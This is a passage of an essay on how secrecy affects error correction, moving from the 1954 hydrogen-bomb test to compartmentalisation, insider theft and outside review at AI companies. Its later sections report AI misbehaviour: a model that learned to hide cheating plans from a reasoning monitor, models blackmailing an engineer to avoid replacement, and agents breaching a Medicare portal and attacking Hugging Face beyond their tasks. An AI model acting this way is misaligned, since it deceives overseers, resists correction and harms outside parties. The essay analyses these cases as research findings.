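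The error concerned the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into tritium and helium and leaves a neutron free to react again. The extra tritium increased the fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel.

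With hindsight, the possibility looks easy to spot. A lithium-7 nucleus is slightly lighter than the tritium and helium it breaks into, and the difference in mass corresponds to about 2.5 million electronvolts (the unit physicists use for particle energy). Allowing for recoil, a neutron needs about 2.8 million electronvolts to break the nucleus, and the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons with 14 million. Anyone with a table of atomic masses could therefore have worked out that the reaction was possible, although finding out how often it would happen takes a measurement.

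Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who worked on the bomb, recalled that the people who measured lithium's reactions had missed this one. If so, internal barriers were probably not at fault. The laboratory that designed the bomb also employed the nuclear physicists who supplied the data, and the usual accounts do not mention anyone who had the right answer and could not pass it on.

External secrecy is a more plausible explanation. If the design had been public, many more physicists would have had a reason to ask what fast neutrons do to lithium-7, and one of them might well have measured it. But publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb in 1953 would have given it to the Soviet Union. The realistic alternative was to publish or commission measurements of the lithium reactions without saying what they were for. That would have brought in more experimenters, but they would not have known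 that this number mattered more than dozens of others, and they could easily have measured it only after 1954.

Open review might therefore have caught the error, but the chance of catching it in time was probably modest. Predicting the yield of a new kind of bomb was hard in any case. In the same series of tests, a Los Alamos bomb expected to yield four million tonnes yielded eleven, and a Livermore bomb expected to yield one million yielded about a tenth of that. The wind also carried the fallout towards people. Knowing more about lithium would not have prevented that, although a smaller explosion would have produced less fallout.

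Secrecy was more to blame for what happened afterwards. The American government at first said little about the fallout. Japanese scientists learned much by analysing ash from the fishing boat, and physicists in other countries used their results to work out how the bomb had produced so much radioactive material. The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish its own account until February 1955, almost a year after the test. Outsiders were useful critics once they had evidence, but they had it only because the boat happened to be in the path of the fallout.

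### The errors nobody counts

All four cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did. A mistake that a colleague in the same secret laboratory noticed and fixed within days would hardly ever leave a public trace.

This makes it very hard to work out how well secret projects correct themselves. Suppose that one laboratory makes 100 serious mistakes and quietly repairs 95 of them, while another makes ten and repairs five. Historians who count disasters will find five at each, even though the first laboratory repairs 95 per cent of its mistakes and the second only half. It is also unclear whether the first laboratory is better, since it makes ten times as many mistakes.

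Near misses become known for incidental reasons. The danger at Oak Ridge is well known largely because Feynman was a famous physicist and a good storyteller. The mathematical error in Sandia's warhead signal became known because Congress had ordered a study of peer review. These cases show that barriers can hide an error and that cleared outsiders can find one, but they do not show how often either happens.

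Secret work also tends to look better than it is, because some errors stay hidden until the equipment has to be used. A fault in an untested warhead may go unnoticed in storage, whereas an aircraft that misses its first flight clearly has a problem.

Open science can also be slow to correct errors, though critics often compare secrecy with an ideal kind of open science in which somebody soon notices every mistake. In 1934 Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack objected in print that year that he had not ruled out a nucleus breaking into large pieces, and he had in fact been splitting uranium. Physicists and chemists in several countries could read both papers, but they largely ignored her suggestion for four years, until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Biologists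 believed from the 1920s until 1956 that human cells have 48 chromosomes instead of 46, although any of them could have counted again.

Open publication gave Noddack readers but could not make them take her seriously, just as Woodruff's two hours with Nitze did not guarantee that Nitze would agree with him. Because both papers were published, though, historians can still read them and tell how long the mistake lasted and who could have corrected it. Secret projects could keep similar records for their own use. The American weapons laboratories knew roughly how many reviews they took part in. To judge how well those reviews worked, they would also need to know how many mistakes each one found, how serious the mistakes were, and how many earlier reviewers had missed them.

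## What AI companies keep from their own staff, and why

Several of the private companies that now make the most capable AI models do not let staff see all of their colleagues' work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the best-known restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a practice called "tenting", in which only employees admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used a tent for o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. The Decoder reports that people on the project, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

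Most of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in July 2025. One of them said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that the company was gradually giving more people access to the particular things they needed. The early version was cruder than Groves's rule, which let an engineer get one figure without the report it came from.

OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any one incident. In October 2026, after dismissing three safety researchers, it cited its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that the company put its corporate interests before safety. The company's statement confirms that it has access rules,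 but the details of tenting still depend on the newspaper's sources.

OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The company introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories, blocked internal systems from the internet by default and kept some machines off outside networks. It also put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, on its board.

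### Anthropic and the other companies

In August 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had recently restricted knowledge of its "compute multipliers", improvements in method that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra computing power. Staff learn of a given multiplier only if they need to know about it, so very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one.

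This is the same arrangement of compartments and coordinators as in the imagined project of 1,000 people. Amodei compared it to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work, and encouraged other AI companies to adopt it. If everyone in a company of 1,000 knew every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker and two, I guarantee you have a spy". His claim about leakers is slightly stronger than the result for the imagined project, which was an 86% chance of at least one leak.

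His argument gets stronger as a company grows. Anthropic had about 150 employees when he gave the interview and 2,500 by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). With the same 0.2% risk per person, a secret that everybody knows has a 26% chance of leaking from a company of 150 and a 99% chance from one of 2,500. If only twenty people know it, the chance is about 4% however large the company becomes. A start-up that at first did without compartments can therefore come to need them, even if its new employees are as trustworthy as the old ones.

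Safe Superintelligence, a small company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, takes measures to keep information from outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the company had about twenty employees, discouraged them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and made job candidates leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals. Internal barriers would achieve little there, because the whole staff is no larger than a single small compartment.

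Google DeepMind's best-documented restrictions also concern what it shares outside the company. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. Researchers can still discuss a delayed result with colleagues, so this is weak evidence of compartmentalisation. At Meta, the confirmed facts concern punishment. The company said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about twenty employees for leaking information.

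### Weights, methods, plans and abilities

AI companies hold several kinds of secret, and an internal barrier works much better for some than for others.

| What the company protects | Who needs it | What usually ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mainly the computers that run the model | Theft or deliberate release of the file |
| Algorithmic secrets | Researchers who design and run the training | Departing staff, gossip or independent discovery |
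| Product plans and partnerships | Executives, sales staff and product engineers | The launch or announcement |
| Knowledge of unreleased abilities | Staff who test and use new models | Release of the model |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without paying the enormous cost of training it. But weights are also unusually easy to protect, because people can use a model, test it and even train it further by sending instructions to the computers that hold it, without having a copy themselves.

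The size of the file also makes a model's weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the company limits traffic leaving the protected computers to one megabyte a second, copying the file out would take about 23 days, giving security staff that long to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was introducing limits of this kind, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

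The second rule also reduces the risk of theft more than it may seem to. If any one of twenty people can copy the weights alone, the chance of a theft is again about 4%. If a theft requires two willing people, the chance falls to about 0.07%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because a recruiter who can turn one employee may be able to turn a second. The rule puts little burden on researchers, who keep all the information they need for their work.

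Such a rule cannot protect an idea, because people can remember it without a colleague's permission. Amodei said that some training secrets are like "a one line equation", though others are more complicated. An engineer who knows such an equation takes that knowledge to the next job. Many of the leading companies are in or around San Francisco, and Californian law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. Trade secret law still forbids the engineer to use the equation at the new company, but the former employer will find it hard to prove that the idea came from memory rather than new work.

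A company can protect an algorithmic secret mainly by limiting how many people learn it. It can protect model weights by preventing nearly everyone from copying them, while still letting many people use the model.

A small part of an AI company's knowledge is also worth more on its own than a piece of Groves's jigsaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has ten compute multipliers, each of which cuts the computing power needed for a given model by a quarter. A rival that learns only one still saves a quarter of its computing power. If the savings combine, a rival that learns three saves 58%, and one that learns all ten saves 94%. Compartments still limit the loss, but a rival can get well over half of the benefit from three of the ten secrets.

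People disagree about how much these secrets matter in practice. Buck, an AI safety researcher who works outside the companies, argues in *How useful is the information you get* that the companies do not have very many important secrets. He points to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They are not far behind the best closed models, although their developers have less computing power and worse data.

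Buck acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because developers of open-weight models have probably trained them partly on the answers of closed models, so their methods may be further behind than their results. One commenter on his post had the impression that companies had successfully kept many trade secrets from the public, though not necessarily from each other. If Buck is closer to right, strict compartments around methods protect something of modest value. The case for guarding weights would hardly change, because a thief can use stolen weights without knowing how the company produced them.

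AI companies tend not to keep new abilities secret for long. Buck notes that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months. He thinks competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model, but published test results about a month after it began using the model internally. Keeping a secret for a month or two is much easier than keeping it for years, though a company well ahead of its rivals could wait longer to release a model and would then need more secrecy.

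### Theft by employees

Prosecutors have brought few cases over AI secrets, and the two best-known involve employees. Linwei Ding joined Google as an engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the supercomputing data centres where the company trains AI models. Authorities arrested him in March 2024 and accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

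According to the indictment, Ding copied the material into a note-taking application, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which made the copying harder to detect. Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023. That same week, prosecutors said, he had a colleague scan his access badge so he would appear to be at work.

A need-to-know rule could have protected Google only partly, because Ding's work gave him a legitimate reason to see a good deal about the data centres, much as Fuchs needed the design of the implosion bomb. A narrower rule might have reduced the number of files he took, but Google also needed to notice that he was moving them to a personal account. Ding told potential customers that his company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. That would have taken a lot of money and equipment, and it is unclear whether he could have done it.

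The second case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The device's main component was a small circuit board that anyone can buy for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*, although OpenAI called the device sophisticated.

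In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations. Many dealt with possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Investigators also found a photograph of what appeared to be confidential terms for a partnership with another company. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, his home country. His lawyers say the government has no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and portray him as an overly curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond,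 which prosecutors have asked the court to revoke. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

If the allegations are true, a product engineer got round the company's access rules by recording people who were allowed to know the information. Executives coordinate the work of a compartmentalised company. They hear about every important project and discuss them together, so a room where they meet may be a better target than any single restricted project.

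Prosecutors also say that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an AI tool that OpenAI staff use at work, about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state-backed AI company. After one visit by officials, he allegedly asked it for related internal context, such as Slack messages. It is unclear whether Codex gave him any information he was not entitled to know. But Groves's fear that an enemy would assemble scattered fragments applies to any assistant that can search a whole company's calendars and messages, because it can assemble them in seconds. To preserve compartments, such a tool must draw only on material that the employee asking may read, and even then it will find connections that the people who set the access limits never considered.

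### Intrusion from outside

Attackers can also reach internal discussions without working at the company. In 2026 the security start-up Cathedral tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Its researchers tried for a few days without success. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through weaknesses in other suppliers' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Staff discussed new AI models in some of the messages, РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports.

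Anthropic said the agents had not reached source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into an OpenAI employee forum in early 2023 and took details of discussions about the latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company built its models.

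In both intrusions, the attacker obtained conversations about the most expensive asset but not the asset itself. Protecting that asset first is reasonable if a company has to choose, but the outcome is much less reassuring for algorithmic secrets, since a few messages between researchers can contain a full method. In September 2026, a departing Anthropic developer publicly criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack. Compartments would limit the damage only if they covered message channels as well as code, so a firm that restricts access to its code but lets everyone search old conversations has probably protected less than its managers think.

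### Gossip and distillation

Some information gets out without any theft. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Most researchers he knows through safety work tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what seem to him to be leaks of important secrets.

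He guesses that a job at a leading company would currently help him about as much as seeing everything semi-public, including rumours, 2.5 months early. Company employees he asked gave a similar median estimate. He also thinks that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the gap between his knowledge and the chief executive's, even though some information is compartmentalised.

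These are impressions, and Buck is asking about information that would help him make AI safer, which is not what a competitor wants most. He is also far better connected than most outsiders. A rival engineer needs exact settings and code, which gossip rarely includes. But a rumour that an approach works may be enough to start a competing project, just as news of the Manhattan Project's scale might have persuaded Speer that a bomb was feasible.

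The secrecy around o1 seems to have worked better than OpenAI expected. The central idea of o1 was to train a model by trial and error to reason in writing before it answers. Buck has heard gossip that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. If that is true, limiting which staff knew about it gave OpenAI some extra time before competitors learned of it.

Internal barriers do not protect against distillation, in which a company sends large numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only an ordinary customer's access. The company can gain much of the rival model's ability without seeing its weights or the methods used to build it. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT.

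Tents could not have prevented distillation, yet OpenAI reportedly tightened its internal rules faster because of DeepSeek. The decision makes sense if the company took the new model as a general warning that foreign rivals were closer and more determined than it had thought. But it is the wrong remedy for distillation. The useful defences apply to customers' use of the model. A company can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, and it can show less of the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

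### The case for tighter barriers

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known case for much stricter security. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring over an alleged leak. He expected AI systems to take over much of AI research within a few years. Progress would then accelerate sharply, so a lead of several months could decide which country controlled the world's most powerful technology. A company with a lead could also slow down to deal with safety problems, but if a rival stole its secrets, it would have to keep racing.

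He thought companies should protect algorithmic secrets first, because their researchers were already working out the methods that the decisive models would use. He thought having those methods was as valuable as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He complained that thousands of employees had access to important secrets and that the companies did little to vet them or separate projects. He wanted companies, with government help, to introduce thorough background checks, strict compartments and data centres cut off from outside networks.

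The strongest part of the argument is that a company can't undo a leak once a foreign government has learned its method. If a barrier turns out to be too tight, a manager can loosen it, and the company has lost some time.

But lost time also shortens a lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is six months ahead and that strict compartments slow its research by a tenth, so it loses 1.2 months a year. If theft would wipe out the whole lead, the compartments save time on average only if they cut the yearly chance of that theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a two-month lead, they would have to cut it by more than 60 points. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on the lead being large and on methods being as valuable as he believed. If Buck is right about the companies' secrets, the case is much weaker.

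The case for restricting access to model weights does not depend on that dispute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It defines five levels of security according to the attackers each should withstand. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when a theft is among their top priorities. The report recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Most researchers can work without a copy, so these measures hinder research far less than stopping researchers from talking to each other.

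A year earlier, Amodei had said that Anthropic could not protect its weights at the highest level, against a state that made stealing them its top priority. "They would succeed," he said. Anthropic wanted an attack on it to cost more than training a comparable model, which in 2023 meant roughly a hundred million dollars, but it had not reached that point.

Security has improved since then. OpenAI has introduced tents and searches its meeting rooms for listening devices. A specialist team found one in September 2026 during such a search, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). Anthropic's May 2025 security standard included more than 100 controls, but the company designed it mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without the resources of a leading state. It did not cover sophisticated insiders, the people compartments are chiefly meant to stop.

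## What internal secrecy costs AI research and safety work

Access rules that slow down a spy may also stop an AI company's researchers from noticing each other's mistakes. Tents and need-to-know lists keep information from other teams within the company, whereas external secrecy keeps it from rival companies and the public. A company could abolish every tent without telling a competitor or a regulator anything new. Complaints about secretive AI companies are often about external secrecy, and so is most of the recent evidence.

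| Barrier | Who lacks information | What they may not know | Error that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between teams | A company's safety researchers | How colleagues trained a model | They trust a test that the training has spoiled |
| Between companies | Safety teams at rivals | Methods that failed, and flaws in similar models | They rely on a safeguard that a rival has seen fail |
| Between companies and the public | Governments, academics and users | Incidents, new abilities and unpublished results | They leave a weakness open, or plan for slower progress |

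### Safety teams and training teams

Companies check a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training can make this check unreliable. They caught a model writing plans to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised it heavily for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and went on cheating.

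A safety team that finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning therefore needs to know whether anyone applied such a penalty earlier. If the team is not allowed to know the training method, it may mistake concealment for good behaviour. The people who do know the method may not think to warn the team, just as the discoverers of neptunium did not see how their result related to fission.

Buck and Anders suggest in *How useful is the information you get from working inside* that how companies combine safety training with capability training might matter a good deal for judging whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Some company employees told Buck that learning how their models were trained had moderately changed their view of the danger. Others said it had made little difference.

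Hardly anyone has said publicly that an access rule cut them off from safety-relevant work, and staff who have spoken out mostly describe other barriers. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said that year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said the chief executive, Sam Altman, had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. The board's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety.

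The lack of testimony is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. Nobody has yet documented a safety failure caused by barriers between teams, so the case against them rests mainly on a plausible mechanism and an experiment.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics shows more clearly how well an AI company checks its own work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others to repair proofs and correct statements, according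 to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Accounts differ on who noticed the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits unnamed "experts", who could have been inside or outside the company.

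If the audit found the error, OpenAI's checking was competent but late. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript contains the date 18 September, so the text had apparently existed for eighteen days before publication. If outsiders found the error, they caught within a day what the internal check had missed. Either way, OpenAI published before it had finished checking. It probably chose to do so for speed, because it described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some might contain errors. Nobody has suggested that an access rule kept the mistake from an employee who would have spotted it, so the episode is evidence about hurried checking more than about compartmentalisation.

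A stricter check was available for about 42% of the main results, which came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Roughly 216 of the 372, including the withdrawn group, had no Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, is more favourable in *New Math from OpenAI*. He argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more. The three withdrawals and fourteen revisions affected 2.4% of the manuscripts, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. But that count was taken after a day and depends on how many manuscripts people had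 read by then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own area and found only seven relevant.

Publication also does little to correct errors if readers cannot follow the text. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

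OpenAI withheld information that could have made the release more useful. The model failed on more than 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, but the company did not publish a list of these failures. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants it to. The list would show where the model is weak and how selective the reported successes are. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI provided the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results.

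### What outsiders noticed

Outsiders sometimes correct a company because they know something nobody inside does. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, quickly explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. More discussion inside OpenAI might have prompted someone to ask Bloom what he meant by "open", but only he could say for certain.

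In September 2026, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the motion of fluids, and the company released a paper with a Lean verification. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the code did not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The computer check covered the code but not whether the paper explained it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

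OpenAI was more secretive about its next major result, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The model wrote a proof on 9 September, and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October and announced the result ten days later. It gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* reports that OpenAI's own mathematical advisers called for the text's immediate release.

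In November the committee accepted the proof and released the Lean code, but it withheld the written explanation while it prepared its own. Within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations from the code, according to Woit's later post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. By then, keeping the text secret no longer protected much. The committee's review was still useful because it also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier human work.

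Doubts about credit can make outsiders more secretive too. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If scientists decide they can't, the companies will hear from fewer of the specialists who could correct them.

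Mathematical work is unusually easy for outsiders to check because a proof contains nearly everything a critic needs. Checking a company's claim that a model behaves safely requires training records, test results and the model itself. A critic who has only the claim may find it unconvincing but can seldom show that it is wrong.

### Reading OpenAI's training record

Outsiders can do more when a company publishes measurements. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI measured it on its own computer code.

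METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown. Under a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If that fraction is 11%, the first increase removes 11 points out of 100, the second removes 9.8 of the remaining 89, and later ones remove even less.

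This matters for safety because governments and researchers plan around a rate of progress. Someone who extrapolated from the years before 2026 would expect more time to prepare than the new record suggests. OpenAI's staff could have seen the acceleration as it happened, but METR could analyse it only after the company chose to publish. METR also had to accept the measurements without checking them, because outsiders cannot repeat tests on OpenAI's private code. One company's record is weak evidence about the whole industry, but METR's calculation shows how much outsiders can learn from a small disclosure.

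Earlier secrets had similar effects. Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its amount of training data, before Google DeepMind published them. The laws would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. Buck also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before others that scaling up one kind of training for AI agents would not by itself bring massive gains. If so, outsiders may have overestimated how fast AI would progress.

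### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

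For about three months, the company whose agent had got into the portal did not warn the people responsible for it, so they had less reason to search their records or look for the weakness. Somebody with worse intentions could have used the same weakness. The minor effects of the breach don't show that the delay was safe, because the harm from a late disclosure depends on what happens in the meantime.

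The explanation for the delay depends on when OpenAI's staff understood what the agent had done. If they knew in June, they or their managers withheld the information. If they worked it out only in September, the company had too little oversight of its agents, and a stricter duty to report would have changed nothing. A barrier between teams could produce the same delay if engineers saw strange network traffic but did not know which experiment had caused it.

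According to Fortune, OpenAI had published nineteen cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The law generally did not require this much disclosure. But publishing a case months later for researchers to study is a poor substitute for telling the victim at once. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that AI companies, under very light federal regulation, decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

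### Duplicated safety research

Companies also keep some of their safety research to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. Research often goes unpublished simply because writing a paper takes weeks and many results seem too small to be worth the effort.

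Critics argue that secrecy makes other people repeat the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies need the same method for monitoring AI agents, and that developing it takes ten researcher-years but adapting a published version takes two. If they work separately, they need fifty researcher-years in total. If one of them publishes its method, they need eighteen, and the other thirty-two could go to problems that nobody is working on. The Chinchilla scaling laws were not safety research, but they look like a real case of such duplication, because people at three companies seem to have known the result before any of them published it.

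A second company may find that a method fails on its own models, but this helps the others only if they hear about it. Suppose a useless safeguard has a 5% chance of passing any one company's test by luck. The chance that it passes at least one of five companies' tests is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. A company that could see the others' failures would probably test again. If each company sees only its own result, one whose test the safeguard passed may rely on it for years.

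The size of this loss is unknown because outsiders cannot count unpublished results. Some ideas also spread informally between companies, and some research that critics consider secret is at least partly public. Buck gives character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, as an example of work that outsiders know very little about. A commenter on his post replied that it is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes its specification for how models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and helped with an open implementation.

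Which papers a company withholds matters more than how many. In the Financial Times report on Google DeepMind's delayed papers, former researchers also said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals' models. If a company publishes its reassuring results and holds back the others, outsiders who read every published paper will still be too optimistic.

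### The case for holding back

Some safety research is dangerous to publish. People can use a paper on getting past a model's safeguards to do just that, at least until the company fixes the flaw. Other safety research helps rivals build more capable models. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models do what people intended. The method, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate more highly, then helped turn models into commercially successful chatbots. Methods for supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check could also improve both safety and capability.

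These are good reasons to withhold a recipe for a time, but much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a safeguard failed. For example, a company can report that testers bypassed a filter in a third of their attempts without publishing the prompts they used.

Companies also disclose a good deal already. With most major models they publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported that in an invented scenario the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Much of the press coverage treated this as a fault peculiar to Claude. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on sixteen models from several developers, and reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) that in one scenario models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek also resorted to blackmail in most runs.

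The first company to report a problem may take the blame for a fault its rivals share, which gives all of them a reason to keep quiet. System cards cannot remove that incentive, because the company chooses most of what goes into them. They still contain far more than Groves would have released, and they have given outside researchers problems to study.

### Evaluators with confidential access

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims without making its secrets public. They work much like the cleared reviewers at the weapons laboratories, except that the company usually decides what they may see.

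For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training, which helped METR judge whether it could rely on that reasoning. A safety team without access to training details would need much the same information. In return for this access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could allow for it. But a veto over the text is a serious weakness, because OpenAI could use it when an unfavourable finding mattered most.

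Access to information may not be enough when there is too much to read. Axios reports that OpenAI agents meant to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task. Outside investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They might have found more with more staff and time.

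Evaluators would be most useful if they could see training records as well as finished models, publish without the company's approval (except for narrow security redactions), and tell a regulator about a serious danger immediately. Even a company with nothing to fear from an evaluation would dislike letting evaluators report to a regulator, because more people would know its secrets. But ten evaluators add little to the risk of leaks at a company where thousands of employees already have some access.

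### Tests and exchanges between companies

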